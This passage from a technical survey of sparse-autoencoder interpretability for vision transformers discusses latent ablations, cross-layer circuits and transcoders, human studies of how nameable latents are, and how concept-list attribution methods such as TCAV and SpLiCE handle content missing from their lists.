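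Ablating random latents changed almost nothing, so the effect comes from the chosen latents. But the strict improvements are small. CelebA's worst-group accuracies are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests the group has 180 images, so a rise from 77.8% to 81.1% would be six more correct answers. The table also reports the best of twelve layers and several SAEs, selected after the results were known. The relaxed results are more convincing, but even there CLIP classifies less than half of the worst Waterbirds group correctly.

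Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features, such as backgrounds, separate best in early layers, before they mix with other features, while local features, such as blond hair, separate best in later layers. The results fit this idea, but they cover only two tasks, so it is still a guess.

Their third test concerns typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a photo of something else and CLIP labels it a tiger. The researchers found latents that were more active on images with added text, included others with similar atoms, and ablated all 495, about 1% of the dictionary. Accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.7 points. An earlier defence that changes the text side of CLIP reached 73%, 66% and 83%, so ablation alone beat it only on the second benchmark. Combining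 the two gave 73%, 67% and 88%.

This is good evidence that CLIP uses the set as a whole to read text. It is weak evidence about any single latent, because ablating 495 atoms together can remove information that none of them carries alone.

### Following features from layer to layer

The edits so far link features in one layer to the model's output. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tries to show how features build on one another across the whole model. It trains TopK SAEs on the residual stream of every layer in a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. It then treats each latent, averaged over all tokens, as a node and connects nodes in neighbouring layers.

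Testing every connection by intervention would take too long, so the researchers estimate its importance with gradients. Let $m$ be the score of the target class minus the average score of all classes. For a latent $u$ and a latent $d$ in the next layer, the importance is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. If $u$ is 3 above its median, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 0.2 to the class score, the connection is worth 0.3.

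The search starts at the last layer and keeps the $k$ most important latents. In the layer before, it keeps the $k$ latents with the strongest connections to those, and so on back to the first layer. The result is called a circuit. To test one, the researchers compare the class score of the circuit $C$ with that of the full model $G$ and of an empty circuit:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

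If the full model scores 10, the empty circuit scores 2 and the circuit scores 8, faithfulness is 75%. The table gives the averages for 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Latents chosen by total importance | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Latents chosen by connections | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
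| Neurons, same method as the last row | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and correcting them made the largest difference for DINOv2 and CLIP. The gap between SAE latents and neurons is also large, which supports using an SAE for this purpose.

The 94.1% is an area under a curve, so it averages over circuits of every size, from zero nodes to all of them. The published diagrams are small enough for a person to read, with three nodes per layer, or roughly 0.1% of the latents, and the average doesn't show how faithful circuits of that size are. The connections are also only partly confirmed. When the researchers removed a circuit's latents at one layer, its later latents lost about 54% of their activation on the same kind of average, compared with 31–36% for random circuits.

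Each layer also has a node for the SAE's error, so that the graph includes what the dictionaries missed. The researchers' cut-off allowed this to be up to 15% of the variance. But an error node has no name and can contain anything, so a circuit that relies on one is only partly explained.

In the circuit for a Granny Smith apple, the latents seem to explain only part of how the model combines colour and shape. Early layers contain latents for green, layer 6 has latents for round shapes, layer 8 has latents for round fruit, and layer 9 has a latent specific to Granny Smiths. On closer analysis, the error term also seems to play a significant part in the step from layer 8 to layer 9, where the apple latent forms.

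The most practical test used seven ImageNet classes with known misleading cues, such as graffiti for freight cars, bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus trees for koalas. For each class, the researchers traced the circuit of a single image, picked out the latent for the cue by hand and ablated it. They measured how well the model distinguished images of the real class from images that showed only the cue. This score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all training images of a class scored 0.917 on the same measure.

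These edits are among the best evidence that named latents do what their names suggest, because a name based on one image predicted the effect on many others. But the task was easier than a general audit would be, because the researchers already knew which cue to look for.

### Replacing part of the model

The residual replacement model describes what a layer's features are before and after its computation, but not how attention and the MLP produce the change. Transcoders address the MLP. While an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder receives the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through a sparse code. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained a version for CLIP in which each layer's code also helps to predict the outputs of later layers:

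$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\,W^{i \to j}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the sparse code at layer $i$, and $W^{i \to j}$ holds the atoms it contributes to layer $j$. Because the output is a sum, one can calculate how much each earlier layer adds to it.

If the transcoder's predictions are accurate enough, it can replace the original MLPs in CLIP. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes for CLIP ViT-B/32, with 128 active latents per token in each layer. Layers are numbered from 0.

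| MLPs replaced | On the CLS token only | On all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Layers 10–11 | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Layers 7–11 | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Layers 3–11 | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| All layers | 80.9% | 68.9% |

Replacement works well in the later layers. In the early ones, errors on patch tokens build up, because each layer receives the imperfect output of the one before. A simpler transcoder without connections between layers did about as well, scoring 70.1% when it replaced everything. The high scores in the CLS column come from an easy test, in which the patch tokens keep their original MLPs and attention still brings their information into the CLS token at every layer.

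Chatzoudis and colleagues also checked the contributions at the last layer. On ImageNet-100, removing the most important source layer lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four most important of the twelve left it at 80.6%. On CIFAR-100 the two tests gave almost the same accuracy, 59.7% without the most important layer and 60.0% with only the top four, compared with 61.3% for the full transcoder.

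The results of these tests apply to whole layers, not to individual named latents. They support using the transcoder as a stand-in for the later MLPs, but someone would still have to name its latents and test them one by one. Like the circuits, the transcoder doesn't explain what determines which information attention moves.

### What a successful edit leaves open

An edit can succeed even when the feature's name is incomplete. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "car" latent in a street scene, the cars disappeared from the segmentation, but so did a van. "Vehicle" would have predicted this result better, but if the scene had contained no van, the result would have fit both names. Choosing between them would require scenes with buses, lorries and perhaps trains.

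A feature's name can also include a concept that has no effect on the model's output. If a linear classifier with weights $w$ reads the edited layer directly, the edit changes its score by $(z_i' - z_i)\,(w \cdot a_i)$. Suppose the atom for "blue feathers" is 0.6 times a direction for blue plus 0.8 times a perpendicular direction for feathers, and the classifier uses only the blue part. Suppressing the latent lowers the score for blue jay as expected, which seems to confirm the whole name, even though the feathers part contributed nothing. Editing the two parts separately would reveal this, but someone would first have to suspect that the atom has two parts.

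A failed edit is also ambiguous, because two latents may both carry the information that a bird is blue. Removing only one may then leave the prediction unchanged, even though the model uses both. This could happen often, since large dictionaries split features across several latents. Testing latents in groups helps only if we know which ones belong together.

Passing the test also does not show that the model is organised around the latent. In the earlier example of hues stored on a circle, two SAEs divided the same circle into different colours. Pushing an activation along any atom from either SAE would change the hue that the model outputs, so both dictionaries would pass the test even though neither would be the model's own list of colours.

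## How many features resist a human label?

The latents that researchers edit usually already have names. Many others never get one, and the percentage without a name depends on which latents one counts and what one accepts as a label.

Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents, 2,000 of them dead, and people find good names for 2,400. Names then cover 24% of all latents and 30% of the live ones. If 1,000 latents account for most of the effect on the model's predictions and 900 of these have names, names cover 90% of that group. Coverage can also be measured by activity. In the SAEs that Papadimitriou and colleagues trained on SigLIP 2, 512 latents accounted for about 99% of all activation, so naming only those would cover nearly all the activity.

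Standards for a label vary just as much. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, accepted a word as a label only if it met strict numerical conditions. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, researchers annotated 6,600 latents by hand and reported what they saw. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether people could find a feature in a new image and describe it in their own words. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, asked experts whether latents inside a vision-language model had one clear meaning.

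| Study | Latents examined | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | All 6,144 in a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP | One word vector is close to the atom and far closer than any other | 140 named (2.3%) |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | 200 per layer in three models | Annotators find a common pattern | Clearest in early and late layers; shares shown only in charts |
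| Colin and colleagues | 545 to 1,305 per model, chosen for their importance to predictions | People locate the feature and describe it | Median location score of 71 to 86, where 50 is chance |
| Rajaram and colleagues | A small random sample from five layers of a language model | An expert sees one clear meaning | "Highly interpretable", though only slightly more so than neurons |

Only Zaigrajew and colleagues report a percentage for a whole dictionary. Their figure of 2.3% is far too low to use as an estimate of the share of latents that people could understand.

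### What a strict rule leaves unnamed

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained SAEs on the image embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14 and named the latents with the nearest-word method. The vocabulary was the most frequent single words in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images. The method always returns some word, so they added three conditions: the cosine between word and atom had to exceed 0.42, the best word had to score at least twice as high as the second-best, and each latent could keep only its best match. A latent for smiles passed with a cosine of 0.59, and its top images and captions all involved smiling.

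The table shows how many latents met every condition in dictionaries of three sizes. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each embedding several times, starting with only the most active latents and adding more each time. The researchers' version differs slightly from the one described earlier because it gives extra weight to the reconstructions that use few latents.

| Design | 6,144 latents | 12,288 latents | 24,576 latents |
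|---|---|---|---|
| L1, weakest penalty | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| L1, strongest penalty | 97 | 31 | 16 |
| TopK, $k = 32$ | 216 | 197 | 203 |
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 238 | 232 | 238 |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 134 | 126 | 127 |
| Matryoshka | 140 | 132 | 121 |

For TopK with $k = 64$, the smallest and largest dictionaries have the same number of named latents, so the named share falls from 3.9% to 1.0%. The larger dictionary's extra latents may respond to finer distinctions that have no separate entry in a list of single words, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary is harder to understand. Leaving out the smallest dictionary's 335 dead latents makes little difference, raising its share only to 4.1%.

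Changing the conditions has a larger effect. In the smallest TopK SAE with $k = 32$, 1,021 latents (17%) were the best match for some word with a cosine above 0.42, but only 216 (3.5%) also met the other conditions. The paper's text says that about 10% of 37,445 "neurons" passed for TopK SAEs, but 37,445 is six times the number of latents in the SAE and is more likely the number of words in the vocabulary.

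The rule that the best word must score twice as high as the next is meant to catch latents with no clear meaning, but it also rejects good names that have synonyms. The vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so if an atom has a cosine of 0.55 with "blue" and 0.50 with "bleu", the ratio is only 1.1 and the latent stays unnamed, although the two words mean the same thing. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that overlapping and meaningless words in the vocabulary prevent firm conclusions about how many concepts the SAEs learned.

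The number of latents that pass the 0.42 threshold also depends on whether the SAE's offset is subtracted from a word's vector before the word is compared with an atom. When the researchers subtracted it, the highest cosines were only about 0.15 to 0.2, so the same threshold would have left the dictionary with no names instead of over a hundred. They left the offset in because the higher cosines agreed better with their own inspection of the latents. For more than 95% of the words, the closest latent was the same either way.

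Unnamed latents produce most of the strongest activations, which suggests that some of them are important. In the TopK SAE with $k = 32$, Zaigrajew and colleagues found 113 cases where a latent's value exceeded 15, and only six involved a named latent. For the Matryoshka SAE, it was eight out of 21. They suspect that a tight limit on the number of active latents pushes SAEs towards composite features, which no single word describes.

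### What annotators found in 6,600 latents

A latent that no word closely matches may still be easy to understand, because a person can describe it with phrases and drawings. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examined 200 latents from each of 11 layers in a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers described each latent, sorted it into one of 11 categories, and checked one another's work. Seven are straightforward: line, shape, colour, texture, object, background and position. The other four show how hard it is to say which latents have a label.

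| Category | When the annotators used it | Is there a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The images share a high-level idea, even if no single word describes it | A phrase, if not a word |
| Miscellaneous | The patches clearly have something visual in common but fit no other category | Often only a rough description |
| Polysemantic | Several groups of patches or images each show something different | Several labels, but no single one |
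| Uninterpretable | The patches and images have nothing recognisable in common | None |

A strict count of failures would include only the uninterpretable latents, while a count of latents without a single label would add the polysemantic ones and perhaps some of the miscellaneous ones. The paper charts the size of each category but gives no percentages. The charts show the same general shift in all three models, from colours and lines in the early layers to objects and other high-level content in the late ones.

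The researchers made the 6,600 annotations themselves. To check whether their familiarity with the subject had biased them, they also ran a blind test with 16 students who had no background in this kind of research. For each layer, they drew 640 displays at random from SAE latents and neurons, without revealing which was which. Raters were asked whether they could interpret each display. They answered "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) and added a short explanation. Both the students and the researchers rated the latents as clearly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

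An average on this scale doesn't show what share of the latents is interpretable. A score of 0.7 could mean that raters understood 70% of the latents and none of the rest, or that they answered "yes" for 40% and "maybe" for 60%. The test also didn't check whether the explanations were right.

Ratings were generally lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. The researchers say middle-layer features are often more abstract and take considerable effort to interpret. They mention latents for the narrow space between two objects and for geometric constructions such as vanishing points. Both examples can still be described, so a low rating can also mean that the raters needed a long time to find a description.

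The way the latents were displayed may explain part of the dip. The researchers showed the patches that activated a latent most, which helps with early layers, where a latent may fire on a single patch. They also showed the latent's typical class labels and the classes its atom favours when passed directly through the model's classifier, which helps most with late layers. Neither kind of information suits a middle-layer latent that depends on an arrangement of several objects but not on any particular class.

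For early layers, the way images were displayed clearly affected how easily people could interpret the latents. Lim and colleagues had found the latents in CLIP's layer 2 harder to interpret than those in later layers, but with close-ups of the active patches, the annotators found early latents consistently interpretable. For example, one latent in the first layer of the supervised ViT responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner fits neatly into a single patch. This pattern would be hard to see in a whole photograph with dozens of corners.

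### Clear to the eye but hard to name

People can recognise some features, such as curve detectors, at once but have no separate words for them. Researchers already knew of curve detectors from convolutional networks. To study them in the supervised ViT, the annotators generated images with a curve in each patch, varying its angle and curvature. They recorded a latent's highest activation for every angle. Each curve detector in the second layer responded to a particular angle, and together they covered all angles.

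"Curve" would be a correct name for all of these latents, but it wouldn't distinguish them. "Curve that opens downwards and slightly to the left" is better, though still less precise than a plot of activation against angle. A nearest-word method can't produce either the phrase or the plot.

The same study found latents that respond to a position in the image regardless of what is there. To identify them automatically, the researchers calculated how much a latent's activity depends on the patch. If $f_p$ is the share of images in which the latent is active at patch $p$, and $f$ is the average of these shares over all $T$ patches, the measure is

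$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

A latent that is equally active everywhere scores 0. In an image with 14 rows of 14 patches, a latent that is always active in the top row and never elsewhere has $f = 14/196$ and scores 0.26, well above the researchers' threshold of 0.05. In early layers, latents above the threshold responded to specific rows, columns or single patches. In deeper layers the regions became blurrier, and at every depth the latents together covered the whole image.

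The top images of a position latent could show anything, since only the location of the active patch is constant. Someone who sees them without the patch marked would probably call the latent uninterpretable. A map of the latent's average activation at each patch position, taken over many images, makes the pattern obvious.

Some of these hard-to-name latents appear to contribute to later features with simple names. One circuit links a latent for the left side of objects to position latents in earlier layers. Another links a detector for the upper half of a curve to earlier line detectors, and those to still earlier latents for colour contrast. These connections, like those in the circuits described earlier, are only estimates.

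### Can people find and describe the features?

A rater who answers "yes" may have misunderstood the latent. Colin and colleagues therefore gave people tasks that could be scored. They recruited about 440 participants online and analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

Colin and colleagues designed new tasks because people could score above chance on a common earlier test without seeing strongly activating images. In that test, people view images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the feature. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for a ViT, probably because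 they could rule out the image that resembled the weak examples. Such elimination may also explain part of the benefit that Gu and colleagues found when they added low-activation images.

For the new study, Colin and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with $k = 38$ on patch tokens from the end of six vision transformers. Five of the SAEs have 7,680 latents, and the one for the small supervised ViT-S has 3,840. They picked one ImageNet image for each of 559 broader classes, and for each image took the three latents that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction, leaving out latents active on more than 10% of patches. Many images shared the same important latents, so the selection contained only 545 different latents for CLIP, or 7% of its dictionary, and 1,305 for the supervised ViT-B, or 17%. The study covers the latents that matter most for classification, so it can't show how many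 in a whole dictionary resist a label.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activate the latent, a heatmap for each, and a computer-generated image that activates the latent as strongly as possible. The heatmaps come from RISE, which was also used in the earlier test of DINOv2's "Elsewhere" latents. RISE hides random parts of an image, so the heatmaps show which parts a latent depends on, and these aren't always the parts where it fires.

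In the location task, participants clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with less heat than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with less heat than the average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If 70% of the pixels are below the average heat, a click on a pixel hotter than 91% of the others scores 0.85, and a click on one hotter than only 35% scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance because it corresponds to a pixel of average heat. For a feature confined to a small area, random clicks would score slightly lower, since most of the image is cooler than average. But people don't click at random, and someone who always chose the main object could score well on many features without understanding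 them.

In the description task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. It covered about 300 latents per model. The researchers calculated two scores for the answers:

- Plausibility is the average similarity, measured in CLIP, between the description and close-ups from the nine images. It ranges from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions of unrelated features average 0.19.
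- Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model.

The table gives each model's median scores, with location scores multiplied by 100, and the average confidence.

| Model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
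| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All six models scored well above chance on both tasks, so most of the important features must mean something to people. CLIP, SigLIP and the two DINO models did worse than ViT-B, a supervised model of the same size. The description scores are harder to judge because the plausibility range is narrow. ViT-B's median lies about halfway between chance and the highest score, and SigLIP's about 40% of the way.

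The confidence ratings give reason for caution about studies that rely on people's own sense of understanding. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last on location and agreement and second to last on plausibility. They apparently saw a pattern in its images, but they often chose different patterns from each other or couldn't use the pattern to find the feature in a new image. The "yes" and "maybe" ratings in the blind test with the 16 students could be wrong in the same way.

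Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models (large models trained for general use) are consistently less interpretable than supervised ones. The evidence is strong for DINOv2 and SigLIP but weaker for CLIP and DINOv3. When they scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different attribution method, the gap in location score between CLIP and the supervised ViT-B shrank from 6.3 points to 1.6 (72.2 against 73.8). The smaller supervised model scored 69.2, which put it below both CLIP and DINOv3. The test may also favour supervised models, because they learned from human class labels and the study chose its features with an ImageNet classifier.

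### High ratings inside a language model

Rajaram and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about LLaVA-NeXT, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model. Their SAEs use activations from five layers of the language model, not from CLIP, so the result applies only indirectly to vision encoders. Each SAE has about 32,000 latents, of which an average of five are active at a time.

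Experts viewed examples from across each latent's activation range, separately for images and text. For each set, they wrote an interpretation or declared it uninterpretable, and they noted whether the image and text interpretations agreed. The paper describes both SAE latents and neurons as "highly interpretable", with latents slightly ahead, but gives the values only in a chart.

The experts had a better basis for judgement than someone who sees only the top images, because weaker activations often reveal a second meaning. But no one tested their interpretations on new images. Neurons also did almost as well as SAE latents, which is odd because the students and researchers in the blind test of vision transformers rated SAE latents far above neurons. Image information may already be easier to put into words inside a language model that has learned to describe pictures. Another possible explanation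 is that the standard was so easy to meet that it hardly separated good units from bad ones.

The sample was also small. The appendix lists 25 latents and 50 neurons from the five layers, and a total of 250. That total matches 50 neurons per layer, but only if the latents aren't counted. If there were 25 latents per layer and experts understood 20 of them, the true share of understandable latents in that layer could plausibly be from 59% to 93%.

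### Why naming fails

Across these studies, a latent can lack a label for at least six reasons, some of them unrelated to the latent itself.

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor display | A corner latent presented only through whole photographs | Show the active patches and the average activation at each position |
| Vocabulary gap | A latent for Christmas trees when the list has only single words | Allow phrases, or ask a person |
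| Mixed content | A latent that fires on park benches and on grass | See whether the images fall into separate groups |
| Diffuse firing | A latent for the lighting of a whole scene | Measure how concentrated the heatmap is |
| Artefact of training | A latent that only makes small corrections to the reconstruction | Look for it in an SAE trained with another seed |
| No existing word | A latent for curves at one particular angle | Vary one property at a time in synthetic images |

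Display and vocabulary are the easiest problems to fix, so it makes sense to rule them out first. They probably account for much of the difference between the 2.3% of features that Zaigrajew and colleagues could name and the far more favourable results of studies with human raters.

Diffuse firing seems to be a real obstacle for people. Colin and colleagues measured how concentrated each heatmap was with a score that compares the sum of its $n$ pixel values with the square root of the sum of their squares:

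$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

For a map of four pixels, $H$ is 1 if only one pixel is active, 0.59 if two are equally active, and 0 if all four are. Across the six models, those with more concentrated heatmaps tended to score better on location, plausibility and agreement (correlations of 0.91, 0.99 and 0.82). Six models are too few to separate the effect of concentration from the effects of other differences between them. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, did much better on location than DINOv2.

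A diffuse latent can still have a good name. Some of the latents that fire only on DINOv2's register tokens respond to motion blur or lighting style, which people can describe but can't point to in one place. Colin and colleagues likewise found that people described some features well but located them badly, and the reverse for others, even though the two scores were closely related when averaged over whole models.

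Models whose similarity judgements matched people's broad categories tended to have more interpretable features. In such a model, a buffalo should be closer to a spider than to grass, because both are animals. Matching people on fine distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly look, had no clear link to interpretability. The link with broad categories fits the idea that some features lack a name because they group images in ways that people don't, but the correlation is again based on six models.

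Mixed content can come from the vision model or from the SAE. A tight limit on active latents makes an SAE more likely to merge things that often occur together, like stripes and yellow in the earlier example. This would explain why so few of the strongest activations in the TopK SAE with $k = 32$ belonged to named latents. A very loose limit lets too many latents activate. The Matryoshka SAE with 6,144 latents has about 1,050 active per image, more than the 768 dimensions of the embedding. Zaigrajew and colleagues believe that low activation values serve mainly to improve the reconstruction and have no meaning of their own. If they are right, a latent that only ever has low values is an artefact with no meaning to name.

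Differences between training runs don't seem to explain why people struggled with the features in Colin and colleagues' study. When the researchers kept only latents that had a counterpart in a second SAE trained with a different seed, no model's location score changed by more than 3.3 points.

None of the four studies reports how many latents fall under each cause. The 6,600 annotations come closest, because they separate mixed content from latents with no visible pattern, but an "uninterpretable" latent could still belong to any of the other groups. For example, it may depend on something that top patches don't show, or have no counterpart in another SAE. It would be reasonable to say that the model uses a feature for which people have no concept only after checking these possibilities.

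### Content that no latent carries

Even if every latent had a name, the names wouldn't cover the whole activation, because the SAE leaves part of it out. In Colin and colleagues' study, the SAEs explained 72% of the variance for ViT-B, 73% for CLIP, 80% for DINOv2 and 90% for SigLIP, so over a quarter of CLIP's variance has no latent to name. SAEs that explained more variance didn't have features that people understood better. SigLIP's SAE explained the most but SigLIP had the lowest plausibility score, while the two supervised models had the highest scores even though their SAEs explained the least.

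The SAEs behind the 6,600 annotations had to leave less than 15% unexplained, measured as the error divided by the squared length of the activation. The definition given earlier divides by the variance around the mean, which is usually smaller, so it would give a higher percentage for the same error.

Some of the missing content may be noise. *Prisma* (2025), which presents open-source tools and trained SAEs for vision models, reports that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions sometimes lowers a model's loss, so removing the error helped in those cases. But the error also contains some information that the models use. The circuit for the left side of objects relies partly on the error node in layer 2, and PatchSAE's reconstructions lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

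The usual naming methods don't work directly on this remainder, because a latent has one atom and a ranking of images, whereas the error is a different vector for every token. Researchers could train a second SAE on the errors, or a better one on the original activations, but either would produce more latents to name.

Zaigrajew and colleagues' results show that better reconstruction may do little to help name latents. With 6,144 latents, their TopK SAE with $k = 64$ left 17.2% of the variance unexplained and had 238 named latents. The Matryoshka SAE left 0.7% unexplained but had 140 named latents. It recovered most of the content that the TopK SAE missed, but that content was spread over latents without labels.

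## What follows for attribution methods that start from a concept list?

Many methods explain a vision model using a list of concepts that someone chose before examining the model. They might attribute 30% of a classifier's score for "harbour" to "water" and 20% to "boats". But SAEs contain many latents that such a list is unlikely to cover, such as detectors for curves at one particular angle. If the model uses an unlisted feature, the explanation may leave that feature's contribution in a residual, assign it to the nearest listed concept, or omit it.

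### Where five methods put unlisted content

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared individual units of convolutional networks with a broad set of images labelled for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. A unit that aligns well with one of these concepts gets its label. The other units get no label, but they can at least be counted. But a unit for wet, shiny surfaces might overlap enough with "water" to get that label, which wouldn't show that the unit also fires on polished floors. When the method is used to compare two networks, it favours the one whose units better match the dataset's categories.

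TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", lets the user define a concept by examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected as few as 30 images for a concept such as "striped". They train a linear classifier to separate the activations of these images from those of random images. The concept's vector $v$ is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. If $h$ is the score for a class, such as "zebra", as a function of the layer's activations, the sensitivity of the score to the concept on image $x$ is

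$$S(x) = \nabla h(x) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes would mean that a small push towards stripes raises the zebra score for 90% of zebra images, not that stripes account for 90% of the zebra score. TCAV tests each concept separately and the scores don't add up to a total, so they can't reveal content missing from the list. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no such translation will cover every human concept.

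An unlisted feature can also end up in a concept's vector. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example images wore suits. An unlisted feature can even reverse a result. Suppose the class score rises by 1 for each unit of water and falls by 2 for each unit of an unlisted feature, so the gradient is $(1, -2)$. With the correct vector for water, $(1, 0)$, the sensitivity is 1 and the TCAV score is 1. If the example photos of water tend to contain the unlisted feature, the vector might instead be $(0.6, 0.8)$, which gives a sensitivity of $0.6 - 1.6 = -1$ and a TCAV score of 0.

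Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the training, typically 500 times, and testing whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. But they vary only the random images, so a bias in the concept's own examples would affect every run.

A concept bottleneck model builds the list into the classifier. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write most variants in a common form:

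$$\hat{c} = \sigma(W_c\,x + b_c), \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_y\,\hat{c} + b_y).$$

The first layer turns the activation $x$ into a score between 0 and 1 for each listed concept, and the second predicts the class from those scores. In the original version, Koh and colleagues trained the concept scores on human labels. Later versions take the concepts from a language model or from an existing bank of concept directions.

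In principle, nothing outside the list can affect the prediction, so a drop in accuracy indicates what the list lacks. In practice, a "water" score of 0.73 can carry more information than whether the picture contains water. If both layers train together, the classification loss can push that score to encode other useful features. Some versions add a residual connection that lets the rest of the activation bypass the list. This makes the omission measurable, but the listed concepts then explain only part of the prediction.

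SpLiCE applies a list to CLIP without training anything. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, leaving out near-duplicates. They subtract the average text vector from the vocabulary and the average image vector from the image embedding, which reduces the modality gap. If the columns of $C$ are the resulting text vectors and $z$ is the image embedding, SpLiCE finds the non-negative weights $w$ that minimise

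$$\lVert Cw - z\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

This resembles an SAE's loss, but the dictionary is a fixed set of words. An image typically gets 5 to 20 concepts. CLIP classified images almost as well from these reconstructions as from the original embeddings, but the reconstructions pointed in noticeably different directions from the originals and often fitted them no better than reconstructions built from random vectors.

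At least part of what the first vocabulary missed was ordinary semantic content, although Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference to "non-semantic" content, such as lighting and camera orientation. They found that adding ImageNet's class names to the vocabulary clearly improved classification, because many classes are species that one or two common words can't describe. The first vocabulary also captured some of the content they call non-semantic, with concepts such as "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw".

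Some of the missing content may not fit any list of separate concepts. The researchers pasted two images into opposite corners of a blank canvas and tried to rebuild the canvas's embedding as a weighted sum of the two images' own embeddings. The average cosine between the sum and the real embedding was about 0.76. The squared cosine is 0.58, so the sum missed about 42% of the real embedding's squared length, even though the list contained exactly the two images on the canvas. The blank space and the smaller size of the images may account for some of the gap.

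The fifth method describes parts of the model instead of whole images. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) assigns text descriptions to CLIP's individual attention heads with an algorithm called TextSpan. The algorithm picks a description from a fixed pool that accounts for much of the variation in a head's output, removes that description's direction, and repeats the search on the variation that remains.

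For one head in layer 20 of CLIP ViT-L, the descriptions include "Image with five subjects" and "Image with a trio of friends", so the head seems to respond to number. Another head in that layer got "Urban nostalgia", "A photo with the letter K" and "Serendipitous discovery", which have no obvious connection. The algorithm always returns descriptions, even if none fits well. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) adds a step in which ChatGPT names the property that a head's descriptions share, which could make a mixed head seem more coherent than it is.

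| Method | What the list explains | Where unlisted content goes |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Individual units | Unlabelled units, or the nearest label |
| TCAV | Sensitivity of a class score | Out of sight, or into a concept's vector |
| Concept bottleneck | A new classifier's predictions | Lost, leaked into concept scores, or a residual |
| SpLiCE | CLIP's image embedding | The reconstruction error, or the nearest words |
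| TextSpan | The output of attention heads | Variation left over, or the nearest descriptions |

### A better fit with a worse attribution

Content that ends up in the nearest listed concept causes the most trouble, because it makes the explanation look better. Suppose a model's output is

$$y = a + 2b,$$

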